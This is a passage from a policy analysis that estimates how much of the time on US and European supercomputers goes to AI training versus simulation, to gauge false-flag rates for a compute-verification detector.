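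Even AuroraGPT would probably use far fewer than the 10^26 operations at which the former US executive order required a report. If INCITE projects together get 60% of Aurora's time, AuroraGPT's award is about 6% of a year on the machine, or about 2 × 10^24 operations at 10^18 a second. Training uses less precise arithmetic, which is faster, but a tenfold speedup would bring the total to only a fifth of the threshold. The team also plans to build several models, from 8 billion to more than 400 billion parameters, so no single run would use the whole award. On this evidence, a detector built for a frontier-scale rule should flag none of the INCITE projects.

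### Cases that show the difficulty

Some projects are easy to code. Andreas Kronfeld of Fermilab leads a lattice QCD project with 2 million node-hours on Aurora and 1 million on Frontier. QCD, or quantum chromodynamics, is the theory of the force that binds quarks into protons and neutrons, and the lattice version solves it on a grid of points in space and time. The team will compute quantities that experiments can check, such as the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The summary does not mention machine learning at all, so the code is A. (MILC, the program whose power use rose with the size of the problem in an earlier test, belongs to the same field.)

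The project on foundation models for materials is just as clearly AI work. Venkatasubramanian Viswanathan's team at the University of Michigan has 1 million node-hours on Aurora to train models that take in several kinds of information about a material and help researchers screen millions of candidates. The summary describes no simulation campaign, and the project's code is D.

The riboswitch project has "foundation models" in its title and gets a different code. Riboswitches are stretches of RNA that turn genes on or off when they bind a particular molecule or metal ion. Jean-Philip Piquemal's team has 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora and will use quantum Monte Carlo, a very accurate but computationally demanding way of simulating electrons, to build a library of how ions bind to RNA. The team will then train its foundation model, FeNNix-Bio, on the results. The project is coded B because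 the quantum simulation probably takes most of the hours, though a funding agency could fairly call it an AI project.

"AI-Controlled Adaptive Modeling of Subsurface Geothermal Systems", led by David Trebotich of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has 1 million node-hours on Frontier to simulate water and heat moving through fractured rock. The model treats the long, narrow fractures in fine detail and the rock between them more coarsely. The summary mentions AI only in its last sentence, as an outer loop that adjusts the coarse part to local conditions. The project is coded C because a learned part steers the simulation, though A would be defensible. Moving it to A would lower Frontier's high AI share from 19.3% to 16.7%.

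A fusion energy project shows that a title can be a poor guide to how a project uses its computing time. Randy Churchill of Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory leads work on "AI surrogates" for plasma turbulence in stellarators, which are fusion devices that hold plasma in a twisted magnetic field. A surrogate is a model that imitates a slow simulation but runs much faster. To train it, the team plans more than a million simulations, each about 60 times as demanding as the simpler simulations used for earlier surrogates, and says it needs Frontier because of the computing they require. Training the surrogate on the more than 300 petabytes of resulting data could still take a noticeable share of the award, but B is the better guess.

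A title can also give no sign that a project uses AI. Dima Kozakov's project at Stony Brook University is titled "System level view at the disease with atomic resolution", which could easily describe a molecular simulation. But the team explains in the summary that it needs Frontier to train and run deep-learning models of protein complexes, so the project's code is D.

Fourteen titles mention AI, machine learning, deep learning, foundation models or language models, but only six of those projects are coded D. Three other projects coded D have none of these terms in their titles. Counting by title alone would put the AI share at 13.6% on Frontier and 31.7% on Aurora, well above the low estimates for both machines.

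### How much the doubtful cases matter

The low estimate depends on which projects are coded C and which are coded D. Arvind Ramanathan's project at Argonne, with 800,000 node-hours on Aurora, will design drugs for proteins that have no fixed shape. It uses generative models to propose molecules, molecular dynamics to study how the proteins move, and reinforcement learning to improve the designs. More of its stated goals involve AI than simulation, but molecular dynamics can use up hours very quickly. Coding the project D would raise Aurora's low share from 17.2% to 19.9%. Coding Peter Coveney's digital twins project D as well would raise it to 21.6%. The balance between AI and simulation in that project is also unclear from its summary.

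Reclassifying either of two projects would not change Frontier's low share much. The share would rise to 10.4% if Churchill's surrogates belonged in D, and fall to 7.0% if Kozakov's protein project turned out to spend most of its time on physical modelling.

The high estimate is softer because so many simulation teams expect someone to train a model on their data eventually. Four projects on Frontier that are coded A come close to B or C:

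- Jackie Chen's simulations of flames in hypersonic engines (400,000 node-hours) could improve machine-learned models of combustion.
- Spencer Bryngelson's team (700,000) mentions the same kind of use for its simulations of collapsing bubbles.
- Stephan Priebe's group at GE Aerospace (1 million) intends to improve its aircraft design models with a mixture of machine learning and physics.
- Brant Robertson's cosmology project (470,000) will use machine learning to "augment the physics" of its simulations, with no further detail.

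Recoding all four would raise Frontier's high share to 26.1%. The equivalent change on Aurora would raise the high share only from 49.0% to 51.5%. Sarah Elliott's database of chemical reaction rates, which was awarded 1.2 million node-hours on Aurora, is coded B because she presents the lack of such data as an obstacle to AI. But many chemists would use the database without training a model, so it could be coded A on a stricter reading, which would reduce Aurora's high share to 44.9%.

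Some projects may use learned models that their summaries don't mention. Boris Kozinsky's team notes that researchers increasingly use machine-learned force fields in molecular dynamics. Two projects on Frontier, with 1.5 million node-hours between them, simulate metals and alloys for fusion reactors, but their summaries don't specify how the projects calculate the forces. If both used learned force fields, they would belong in C, and together with the four projects above they would take Frontier's high share to 30.1%.

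Such an error would not change the amount of training, but it could increase the number of false flags because code C may be the easiest kind of simulation to mistake for training.

### The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge and the rest of the time

INCITE accounts for at most 60% of each machine, so even a perfect coding of its list would leave at least 40% of the time unclassified. ALCC has the next largest share. Its 2025–26 round awarded more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). That total, too, combines time on different machines. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility lists 25 of the projects with time on Aurora or Polaris, starting on 1 July 2025.

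The DOE Office of Science's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC)* estimated that 20 million hours were available in that round on Frontier, 16 million on Aurora and 750,000 on Polaris. The 2026 INCITE totals are 1.9 times as large on Frontier and 1.8 times as large on Aurora. If INCITE received 60% of the hours and ALCC 30%, the ratio would be two, so ALCC seems to be getting close to its maximum share on both machines.

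The AI share of ALCC is harder to estimate. The Department of Energy describes the 2025 awards as ranging from nuclear fusion to "foundational models for AI", so the programme funds some AI, but the description doesn't give the amount. INCITE's share may differ, because ALCC selects its own projects. The AI share of discretionary time is even less clear, and its small test projects could well include a lot of model training.

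Roughly, if the remaining 40% of Frontier's time contained no AI projects, the low estimate of AI's share of the whole machine would be about 5%. If that 40% had twice INCITE's share of AI, the estimate would be about 12%. The corresponding figures for Aurora are 10% and 24%. The non-AI share would therefore be 88% to 95% on Frontier and 76% to 90% on Aurora, so the choice between these assumptions changes the expected number of wrongly flagged jobs by less than a tenth on Frontier and about a sixth on Aurora.

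INCITE awards follow the calendar year, while ALCC awards run from July to June. Projects from the 2025–26 ALCC round therefore shared the machines with 2026 INCITE projects only until the end of June. A figure for the whole of 2026 would need two ALCC lists, each covering half the year.

### Is the AI share growing?

The number of INCITE projects has barely changed. HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* (2023) called the 75 awards for 2024 a record. Argonne National Laboratory's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 81 high-impact projects* reported 81 for 2025, in areas "ranging from drug discovery to cosmology to large language models for science". The number for 2026 is 75 again, and its announcement has the same headline as the one for 2024, so the two are easy to confuse. These counts don't show the AI share, and measuring its trend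 would require classifying the projects in the older lists by the same rule.

The 2026 fact sheets offer a partial substitute, because INCITE labels each project as new or as a renewal of an earlier award. Nineteen are renewals and 56 are new. The share coded D is practically the same in both groups, with two of the renewals (11%) and seven of the new projects (12.5%). Four of the renewals (21%) and 20 of the new projects (36%) are coded B, C or D.

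Those figures would fit a gradual move towards simulations with AI attached and no clear rise in projects that mainly train models, but they are weak evidence. If the renewals had the same mix as the whole list, six would be coded B, C or D, and the actual count of four could easily be due to chance. The "new" and "renewal" labels are also imperfect. Silvia Crivelli's medical language models count as new, although her team had already used an INCITE award to build two smaller ones. AuroraGPT is a renewal, so the largest block of AI time on Aurora was not new in 2026.

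INCITE expects to announce the 2027 awards in November 2026. Aurora's share, now low, will probably depend more on whether the list again includes AuroraGPT or a project of similar size than on any general shift among the other projects.

### What award lists cannot show

An award list gives one number of hours for a whole project, which may do several kinds of computing. Xishuo Wei's fusion team has 1 million node-hours each on Frontier and Aurora. Its summary covers physical simulations with a program called GTC, a learned surrogate for GTC, and a deep-learning program that works from experimental data, but how the team divides its time among them is unknown. The count codes the whole project B and assigns it 2 million node-hours, although node-hours on two different machines are not directly comparable.

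Even a single job can mix simulation and AI. Giuseppe Barca's drug discovery project at the Australian National University uses a neural network to estimate the forces on atoms. When an estimate is too uncertain, the program switches to a direct quantum-mechanical calculation. The share of time spent on AI therefore depends on how often the program switches, which the team may not know before the job has run.

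The codes still limit how much this could matter. If the coding is right, projects coded B or C spend less than half of their hours on training. Even if each spent close to half, and all D hours went to training, training would take no more than about 14% of the INCITE time on Frontier and 33% on Aurora. The real figures are very likely lower.

Award lists also leave out the number of jobs, which we would need to estimate how many would be wrongly flagged. Churchill's team plans to run its million simulations with 600,000 node-hours, so each can use at most about 0.6 node-hours on average. Daniel Eisenstein's cosmology project at Harvard has a similar award of 510,000 node-hours on Aurora for one simulation of 35 trillion particles and 200 smaller ones, an average of about 2,500 node-hours each. If every simulation were a separate job, a detector would have about 5,000 times as many chances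 to wrongly flag a job from the fusion project as from the cosmology project. The fusion team would probably pack many small simulations into each job, but the fact sheet doesn't give the number.

Scientists do not always use all the time they receive. On 1 November 2026 and 1 March 2027, ALCC will take back a percentage of each project's unused hours and give them to other projects, according to insideHPC. If the projects that fall behind were a random mix, the AI share would stay about the same, but a single large award can change it. If AuroraGPT used only half of its hours on Aurora and everyone else used all of theirs, the low AI share there would drop from 17.2% to 12.8%.

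## Award lists for JUPITER and other European machines

JUPITER, at Forschungszentrum Jülich in western Germany, is Europe's first exascale supercomputer. Two organisations allocate its time through several calls for proposals, some of which accept only AI projects. AI's share of the time therefore depends on how much time the AI-only calls offer and how much of it is taken up, as well as on what scientists propose in the open calls.

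JUPITER has 5,884 nodes and 23,536 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026). Each chip combines an ordinary processor with an accelerator, so a node has four accelerators, as on Frontier. The percentages below are shares of the 51.5 million node-hours JUPITER would deliver if every node ran all year. They would be about an eighth larger if calculated from the roughly 5,200 nodes available to the paper's team.

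JUPITER has no clear first day of normal operation. Early access began in May 2025, the inauguration followed on 5 September, and full technical acceptance was expected in February 2026, according to *JUPITER AI Factory gets underway* (2025). In September 2026 the machine was still in the last phase of its build-up. The "first year" used to calculate a share could therefore start on any of several dates.

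### Who hands out the time

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking and the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing jointly manage JUPITER's computing time, according to the launch announcement (EuroHPC JU, 2025). The Joint Undertaking is an EU body that buys supercomputers and shares them among European users. The Gauss Centre is the alliance of Germany's three national computing centres, one of which, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, operates JUPITER.

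EuroHPC paid half of JUPITER's cost, and the German government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each through the Gauss Centre, according to Helmholtz's *Gauss AI Compute Competition for JUPITER use starts* (2025). How they divide the computing time is less certain. For EuroHPC's older machines, EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* gives its share of the time as 35% on the smaller ones and up to 50% on the larger ones. The estimates below assume that EuroHPC gets half of JUPITER's time, which is a reasonable guess.

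Both organisations also run calls that mix AI with other research, so AI's share of these calls can't be inferred from their size. The Gauss Centre's latest large-scale call invites simulation, AI and data-intensive research, according to Scientific Computing World's *Gauss Centre opens call for large-scale supercomputing projects*. According to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale Access call*, EuroHPC's call for the largest projects covers JUPITER and is open to all fields.

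### The calls that accept only AI

Three AI calls or access routes matter for JUPITER. Some count time in GPU-hours (one accelerator for one hour), so the table converts all figures to JUPITER node-hours, at four GPU-hours per node-hour.

| Route | Main users | Size of one award | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss AI Compute Competition | German research institutions and their partners | according to need | 3.75 million node-hours |
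| EuroHPC AI for Science | researchers, public bodies and firms in EU research projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 25% of EuroHPC's time |
| EuroHPC AI for Industrial Innovation | start-ups and other small firms | 1,250 to 600,000 node-hours | 30% of EuroHPC's time |

The German competition is the easiest to classify because its terms, set out in BMBF's *Gauss AI Compute Competition*, only allow training new generative models or adapting existing ones. Every winner therefore belongs in code D, for projects that mainly train or run a model. The terms offer up to 15 million GPU-hours in JUPITER's first six months, which would be about 14% of the machine's capacity over that period. But North Rhine-Westphalia's science ministry (MKW NRW, 2025) gives the period for the same 15 million as a year, which would make the share about 7%.

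The announcement date supports the longer period. Under the terms, the projects were to run from 1 May to 31 October 2025, but idw's *JUPITER selects first AI projects* (2025) announced the first ten winners on 21 November, three weeks after the planned end date.

Even the total computing time awarded in the competition is small by the standards of a frontier-scale rule. The 15 million GPU-hours, shared among ten projects, would keep all of JUPITER busy for about 27 days. The machine's theoretical speed in the 8-bit arithmetic used for AI is a little over 40 × 10^18 operations a second, according to ap Verlag's *JUPITER* (2026), so 27 days at that speed would come to roughly 9 × 10^25 operations. That is just below the 10^26 at which the former US executive order required a report, and real training runs well below the theoretical speed.

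The two EuroHPC routes are connected to its AI Factories, which combine computing time with data, training and technical support for AI developers. JUPITER hosts one of the 19 AI Factories. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) caps the two routes at 25% and 30% of EuroHPC's share of computing time, but doesn't guarantee AI projects a minimum. If EuroHPC has half of JUPITER's time and fills both routes, AI projects get 27.5% of the machine.

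The industrial ceiling on JUPITER would be much easier to reach than the scientific one. IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025) gives the largest award on each access route. At those sizes, 13 industrial projects a year would reach the 30% industrial ceiling, while reaching the 25% scientific ceiling would take 72 projects.

JUPITER may have received little work through the scientific route so far. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) directs applicants to technical documentation for LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and MeluXina, all older than JUPITER. The call dates from April 2025, before JUPITER had any users, and EuroHPC can add a machine at any time.

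The call is also broader than its name. It covers projects that rely on AI models "as part of their research workflow", which could include a molecular simulation with a learned force field. Such a simulation would be code C, which involves no training.

### Coding the named projects

A tally like the one for INCITE requires each project's hours. Without them, the next best option is to count projects, which is nearly useless here.

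Lattice QCD, the simulation of quantum computers and the climate model ICON are three well-known uses of JUPITER, and all are plainly code A, ordinary simulation. Forschungszentrum Jülich (2025) presented early-user results from all three. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025) describes the ICON team's plan to simulate 13 months of the whole Earth system in cells 1.25 kilometres wide. The team used JEDI, a 48-node development system, to prepare larger runs on Alps, a Swiss machine with 10,752 of the same chips, and then on JUPITER.

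The ten competition winners are code D. They include Jürgen Gall's HoMe project in Bonn, which works on vision, robotics and generative AI, and Almut Sophia Koepke's project, a foundation model that learns from many types of data at once. MCML's *Almut Sophia Koepke Awarded Gauss AI Compute Grant for Omni-Modal AI Research* (2025) announced her award. CytoNet, a foundation model for the fine structure of the brain, and the neural network for the atmosphere in *4D Parallelism* are also code D, but they may already be among the ten.

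That network and ICON are a good test for a detector because only the network is a training job, yet both model the atmosphere on the same chips and a funding agency might classify both as climate research.

This gives three projects in A and ten to twelve in D, so AI makes up about 80% of the count. But organisers announce competition winners and rarely announce routine simulation awards. According to ap Verlag, more than 120 projects had applied for time on JUPITER by June 2026. If all the projects not counted here were simulations, AI would make up at most 10%. Some of them very likely belong in B and C, but it's impossible to tell how many from the names alone.

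### A low and a high estimate

The limits on the calls give a narrower range. This table is based on the competition using 7% of the machine's time, with different assumptions about how the rest is used. The open-call figures come from INCITE's awards on Frontier, where code D had 8.8% of the hours and codes B, C and D together had 19.3%.

| Assumption about the open calls | EuroHPC's AI routes unused | EuroHPC's AI routes full |
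|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 7% | 35% |
| Code D at Frontier's share | 15% | 41% |
| Codes B, C and D at Frontier's share | 25% | 47% |

Estimates for JUPITER range from 7% to 47%. The range is wider than Frontier's mainly because it is unclear how full EuroHPC's AI routes are, rather than because projects are hard to classify. About 15% to 25% seems most plausible for JUPITER's first year, when those routes had barely opened there. The open calls might also contain less AI than INCITE does, since European AI teams have their own calls.

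The true figure could fall outside this range. The low estimate would drop if the competition's winners don't use all their hours. The high estimate could be too low, because the policy sets its ceilings as shares of EuroHPC's "overall" time. If that means its time on all machines together, EuroHPC could give AI projects far more than 55% of its JUPITER hours and still follow the rule by giving them fewer hours elsewhere. Using Aurora's 49% for the open calls, instead of Frontier's 19.3%, would also raise the high estimate to 67%.

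The AI share also depends on which part of the machine a verifier monitors. Jülich is to get an additional computing module for its AI Factory, according to heise online's *JUPITER*. If AI users move to it, AI's share of the existing 5,884 nodes will fall, though its share of JUPITER as a whole may rise.

### LUMI and Leonardo

Finland's LUMI and Italy's Leonardo have been running for longer than JUPITER, so their awards should be a better guide. Overall, EuroHPC has awarded 145,161,896 node-hours to 2,334 projects since December 2021, an average of about 62,000 each, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). The total does not separate AI from simulation, or nodes with accelerators from nodes without them.

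According to LUMI, four European language-technology and AI start-ups won 8 million GPU-hours on the two machines in a single competition, to develop large models over 12 months. BMBF says the two machines together have about as many accelerators as JUPITER, so the prize was nearly 4% of their combined capacity for a year. If EuroHPC controls half of each machine, the prize was nearly 8% of EuroHPC's share.

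The four start-ups received the equivalent of about 2 million node-hours, probably about three times what one round of EuroHPC's regular call offered to everyone on LUMI's and Leonardo's accelerator nodes combined. IT4Innovations lists "total resources" of 309,181 units for LUMI's accelerator nodes and 342,092 for Leonardo's. It doesn't state the unit or the period, but the figures are probably node-hours for one round of that call.

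LUMI and Leonardo also temporarily host AI Factories, because the AI machines ordered for the same sites are not ready. The AI share on LUMI and Leonardo could well rise until the new machines open and then fall, even if what European scientists want to compute doesn't change.

### What a quota does to the base rate

INCITE's AI share comes out of a ranking of proposals from all fields. It can jump when one very large project wins, as AuroraGPT did on Aurora, but nobody sets it in advance. A call that accepts only AI works differently. If such calls take a share q of the hours, a share t of those hours goes to training, and training has a share s of everything else, then

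training's share of hours = q × t + (1 − q) × s

Suppose training uses all of the time awarded in AI-only calls and 9% of the time awarded in open calls. Moving 10% of the machine's time from open calls to AI-only calls would then raise training's share by about nine percentage points. When the time awarded in JUPITER's first AI competition runs out, training's share should drop by almost seven points unless another AI-only call replaces it.

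These rules have changed quickly. In 2024 an amendment to the EuroHPC regulation allowed a new access route for AI start-ups and researchers (Council of the EU, 2024). On 1 January 2025 EuroHPC published a combined call for AI and data-intensive work, with year-long awards. Its last regular deadline was 11 April 2025 (EuroHPC JU, *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications*, 2025). On the same day, EuroHPC published the AI for Science call, with six-month awards. A base rate measured on LUMI that March could have been out of date by the summer.

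A quota in hours also doesn't determine the number of jobs. A million GPU-hours could go to 200 beginners on the smallest industrial awards, or cover less than half of the largest one. The beginners would probably submit many short runs, so training's share of jobs might rise much faster than its share of hours.

The separate calls help a verifier because they label projects before any job runs. The invented classifier flags 99% of training jobs and 1% of other jobs. If 90% of the jobs from an AI-only call are training, practically every flag there is correct. If 5% of the jobs from an open call are training, about one flag in six is false. The verifier could focus its checks on the open calls, where a flag is less expected and more likely to fall on a scientist running a simulation.

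A bigger AI quota can mean more false flags or fewer, depending on the rule being enforced. Suppose JUPITER runs 1,000 jobs, and training's share rises from 7% to 41% as EuroHPC's AI routes fill up. If the rule covers all training, the classifier's false flags fall from about nine to six, because fewer jobs are simulations. If the rule covers only undeclared frontier-scale runs, the training jobs are all lawful, so any flags on them are false, and the total rises from about 80 to more than 400.

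## Delivered hours and job records

Award lists and quotas record what a computing centre planned. The two American centres also write a yearly operational assessment for the Department of Energy, which includes the node-hours that jobs actually used. The 2024 assessments cover Frontier at Oak Ridge and Polaris at Argonne. Aurora passed its acceptance tests only in December 2024, so it has no reported hours for that year.

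The usage tables in these assessments break down the hours by programme and job size, with no column for AI. They are useful for checking some of the assumptions behind the award counts, but any estimate of the AI share has to come from other, weaker records.

### Delivered hours by programme

*High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) gives the node-hours that each programme used on Frontier. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *2024 Operational Assessment Report* gives the same breakdown for Polaris.

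| Programme | Frontier node-hours, 2024 | Share | Polaris node-hours, 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 43.4 million | 63% | 2.63 million | 63% |
| ALCC | 18.8 million | 27% | 0.60 million | 14% |
| Discretionary | 6.8 million | 10% | 0.97 million | 23% |
| Total | 69.0 million | 100% | 4.20 million | 100% |

Frontier's shares are close to the 60%, 30% and 10% that Oak Ridge had planned, so the earlier assumption that INCITE takes about 60% of the machine also holds for delivered hours.

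Frontier delivered 72.5 million node-hours, 3.5 million more than the three programmes used. Most of the difference is probably time for Oak Ridge's own staff and for vendors. No award list covers these hours, and some of the jobs would be hard for a detector to classify. In 2024 staff ran High-Performance Linpack, a speed test that solves an enormous set of linear equations, on 9,604 nodes. The test keeps every accelerator busy with matrix multiplication, as a language model does, although it trains nothing. Staff also prepared two AI benchmarks for choosing Frontier's successor. One trains models on neutron-scattering data, and a trial run used up to 4,608 of Frontier's GPUs.

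Projects often use more or less time than their award. INCITE projects on Frontier were awarded 38.8 million node-hours for 2024 and used 112% of that. Their usage had been slightly behind schedule for much of the year, so from October Oak Ridge stopped penalising projects that overran their award by less than 25%.

Overruns like these can shift the AI share a little. Projects that mainly train or run a model have 8.8% of the INCITE time awarded on Frontier for 2026. Suppose total use again came to 112% of the awards. The AI projects' share of delivered time would then be 9.8% if they used 125% of their awarded hours, and 3.9% if they used half.

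On Polaris, the gap between hours awarded and hours used was much wider in the discretionary programme. Those projects used 966,000 of their 2.86 million node-hours, about a third, which Argonne attributes to most of them being exploratory. Even carefully classifying discretionary awards would therefore be a poor guide to what ran. Some of Argonne's AI work also runs on a separate testbed of specialised AI machines from companies such as Cerebras and SambaNova. The testbed is open to discretionary projects, and work on it does not count towards Polaris's hours.

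### How large the jobs are

Both centres report how much time goes to "capability" jobs, which use at least 20% of a machine's nodes. The threshold is roughly 1,900 nodes (7,700 accelerators) on Frontier and 99 nodes (396 accelerators) on the much smaller Polaris.

| Share of node-hours in jobs on at least 20% of the nodes | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, all projects | 79.1% | 57.6% |
| Frontier, INCITE | 77.9% | 56.2% |
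| Frontier, ALCC | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Polaris, all projects | 52.6% | 55.0% |
| Polaris, INCITE | 56.7% | 61.4% |
| Polaris, ALCC | 61.2% | 54.5% |
| Polaris, discretionary | 41.4% | 37.8% |

Very large jobs are much rarer. On Polaris, jobs that ran on at least 60% of the nodes used 11.8% of the hours in 2024, down from 17.2%.

Frontier's share fell by more than twenty percentage points in one year, even though the definition stayed the same. A verifier who planned around job sizes measured in 2023 would have been badly wrong in 2024.

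On Frontier in 2024, large jobs used a higher share of the hours across all projects than in either INCITE or ALCC, so their share of the remaining hours must have been higher still. That share works out to between 71% and 77%, depending on whether "all projects" includes staff and vendors. Discretionary projects on Frontier could run large jobs even though their average award was only about 28,800 node-hours, because a job on 1,900 nodes uses that many in 15 hours. One purpose of discretionary time is to let teams get their code ready for the big competitions, though on Polaris it goes largely to small tests.

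Policy strongly affects these numbers. Oak Ridge aims to use at least 35% of Frontier's hours for capability jobs, and its scheduler gives them priority. On Summit, Frontier's predecessor, the capability share fell from 56.5% in 2023 to 36.9% in 2024, when Oak Ridge filled the machine's final year mostly with 108 projects from a one-off programme. A centre without a capability target would probably run more of its work in small jobs.

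Large jobs use most of the hours but are probably a tiny fraction of all jobs. On Frontier in 2024, large jobs used roughly 40 million node-hours and smaller jobs used about 30 million. If the average large job used 2,500 nodes for six hours, there were about 2,700 large jobs. If the smaller jobs averaged 100 node-hours, there were about 300,000 of them. Both averages are assumptions, but with any reasonable values, large jobs are at most a few per cent of all jobs.

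### What a size limit would do

A verifier looking for frontier-scale training could ignore every job below the capability threshold and miss little, provided nobody splits a run into pieces. In 2024, the Frontier supercomputer reached 11.39 × 10^18 operations a second on a mixed-precision benchmark, which resembles AI arithmetic more closely than the standard test. At that speed, the 10^26 operations in the former US executive order would take the whole machine just over 100 days. A job on a fifth of the nodes would take about 17 months, and real training would probably run slower.

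That proviso matters even when nobody is cheating. Computing centres limit how long one job may run, so a long training run normally saves its state, stops, and continues in the next job. The records therefore list one run as dozens of jobs, and a size limit works better on a project's total node-hours than on single jobs.

A frontier-scale run would be hard to miss because it would take about 23 million node-hours, nearly a third of what Frontier delivered in 2024 and more than the entire ALCC programme used. Oak Ridge already tracks use by job, project and user, so a verifier could rule out such a run from its accounts and would need a power detector only if those accounts might be false.

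Excluding small jobs would not remove all the simulations from a verifier's checks either. Abraham and colleagues include a NASA simulation of supersonic flow that ran on 33,880 GPUs, 90% of Frontier. Wrongly suspending that job would stop nearly the whole machine.

The largest jobs can also be AI. *Learning to Scale the Summit* (Joubert, Messer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed AI use across the many science projects that had run on Summit by about the middle of its life, and examined in detail a set of applications that had scaled AI up to the full machine. The largest jobs at a public research centre are therefore a mixture of simulation and AI, and the proportions may differ from those among small jobs.

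### Job records from Aurora

The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility also publishes records of individual jobs. Its *ANL-ALCF-DJC-AURORA_20260101_20260716.csv* (2026) covers Aurora from 1 January to 16 July 2026, so it overlaps with the 2026 INCITE awards.

According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's data dictionary, its job records include the award programme, the number of nodes, the requested and actual running time, and the exit status, which shows whether the job failed. Numbers replace the names of users and projects. No column gives the program, the libraries it used or the field of science, so the records are not enough to tell AI jobs from simulation jobs.

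The job records are still valuable because the number of false flags depends mainly on how many non-training jobs there are. The Aurora file's size, 165 million characters, allows a rough guess at the total number of jobs. If its entries are as long as the dictionary's examples, each row takes about 450 characters and the file holds around 350,000 jobs. Long lists of node locations could make the rows several times longer, reducing the count to perhaps 100,000. If the 2026 INCITE awards are 60% of Aurora's time, the machine would deliver about 26 million node-hours over the same period, and the average job would use between about 75 and 260 node-hours.

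All jobs from one project carry the same number in these records, so an analyst could also see whether a machine's jobs come from a few campaigns of near-identical runs or from many unrelated users, which affects how false flags cluster. The analyst could use exit status and running time to identify jobs that crashed within seconds, which add to the job count but give a detector almost no data to analyze.

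The dictionary also has columns for the number of separate tasks in a job. These could show how many small simulations a team packs into one submission, which the award lists do not show. But the dictionary's examples come from Mira, an older Argonne machine with a different scheduler, and some of the columns may be empty for Aurora.

The award programme and the hours used might identify the biggest AI project, AuroraGPT, whose award is 50% larger than the next largest INCITE award on Aurora. If one numbered INCITE project has used clearly more hours than the rest, it is probably AuroraGPT, and its total would show whether Aurora's largest block of AI time is being used. This would not work if the project is running late.

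### Telling AI from simulation after the fact

A centre can use four records to find out how much AI it ran, each providing different information: projects' own descriptions, the software libraries users loaded, the Python packages their programs imported, and the programs' names.

Project descriptions are the easiest source to use, and they cover everyone with an award. But as the award lists showed, they describe the purpose of the work better than how it uses computing time.

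Supercomputer users usually load the software they need with a "module" command, and a centre can log each use. The log overcounts use of PyTorch, the most popular library for training neural networks, when someone loads it in a start-up file and then runs a climate model. It undercounts when people install PyTorch in their own directories, as many do to get a particular version.

Containers make the undercount worse. A container packages a program with all its libraries, so the user needs nothing from the centre's own collection. The ASCR Facilities Software Task Force's *Post Exascale Software in the ASCR Facilities Ecosystem* (2025) notes that many of the new users the Department of Energy's centres expect already work with on-demand cloud resources. It advises the centres to consider workflows in which containers play a significant part. If the centres adopt such workflows, module logs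 will miss a growing share of the work, and probably more of the AI than of the simulation.

Monitoring Python shows more directly what a job ran. Most AI programs are written in Python, and a centre can add a few lines to its Python installation that record the imported packages when a program ends. The record shows that a program loaded PyTorch, but not what it used it for, and some ordinary analysis packages import PyTorch in the background. Monitoring can also miss AI use, because a molecular dynamics program written in C++ can run a learned force field without Python. Because the monitoring reports only at the end of a program, it records nothing from jobs that the scheduler stops at their time limit, which is how many long training jobs end.

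The name of the executable, the program file that a job starts, works well for identifying established simulation codes. A job that runs LAMMPS, for example, is molecular dynamics. But the name doesn't show whether the force field is a fixed formula or a neural network, so it cannot separate code A from code C. The name is nearly useless for identifying AI jobs, because their executable is usually "python", which many plotting and data-cleaning jobs also use.

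The methods disagree most about projects that combine simulation and AI. This is the likely result for each of the four codes.

| Code | Project description | Python imports | Executable name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: simulation with no learned part | simulation | simulation | simulation |
| B: simulation that supplies training data | often AI | simulation | simulation |
| C: simulation that runs a trained model | often AI | AI or simulation, depending on how the program calls the model | simulation |
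| D: mainly training or running a model | AI | AI | unclear ("python") |

For counting false flags, the last two columns are more useful than the first, because they put code B with the simulations.

None of these records separates training from inference, because both import the same library. The distinction is becoming more important at Argonne. Papka's *Director's Letter* describes a new service that lets scientists run large language models on the centre's own systems. Thousands of requests to it might appear in the job records as a few very long jobs, or not appear as jobs at all. Records of file activity could help, since training usually reads the same data many times and saves the model at intervals. Simulations also save their state at intervals, so these records would narrow down which jobs are training but not identify them conclusively.

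All of these methods depend on honest users, because anyone can rename a program or hide a library in a container. The methods are suitable for estimating the base rate at a cooperative research centre and for explaining a flag afterwards, but a verifier could not rely on them to find someone hiding a training run.

### The counts that exist

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California serves a much broader group of scientists than Frontier or Aurora and monitors their Python imports. NERSC found that the number of people using deep-learning packages grew more than tenfold between 2017 and 2021. Harrington (2024), in *HPC AI for Science at NERSC*, puts the increase since 2017 at twentyfold.

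If both figures count users in the same way, growth has slowed sharply. A tenfold rise in four years is about 78% a year, whereas going from tenfold to twentyfold in three years is about 26%. There may be fewer scientists left who haven't tried deep learning. Or more of them may now use containers or private installations that the monitoring misses.

Neither figure gives the share of users, let alone of hours. NERSC has more than 10,000 users, so a twentyfold rise brings the share using deep learning to about 2% if ten of them used it in 2017, or about 20% if a hundred did. A person who imports PyTorch once to follow a tutorial also counts as much as a group that trains on hundreds of accelerators for a month.

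Bhimji writes in *ML@NERSC 2024 survey* that NERSC has sent all its users a machine-learning survey every two years since 2018, and received over 200 responses in 2024. Harrington reports from the preliminary results that 37% of respondents claimed to have fully developed machine learning "in production" for science, and that no single use dominated.

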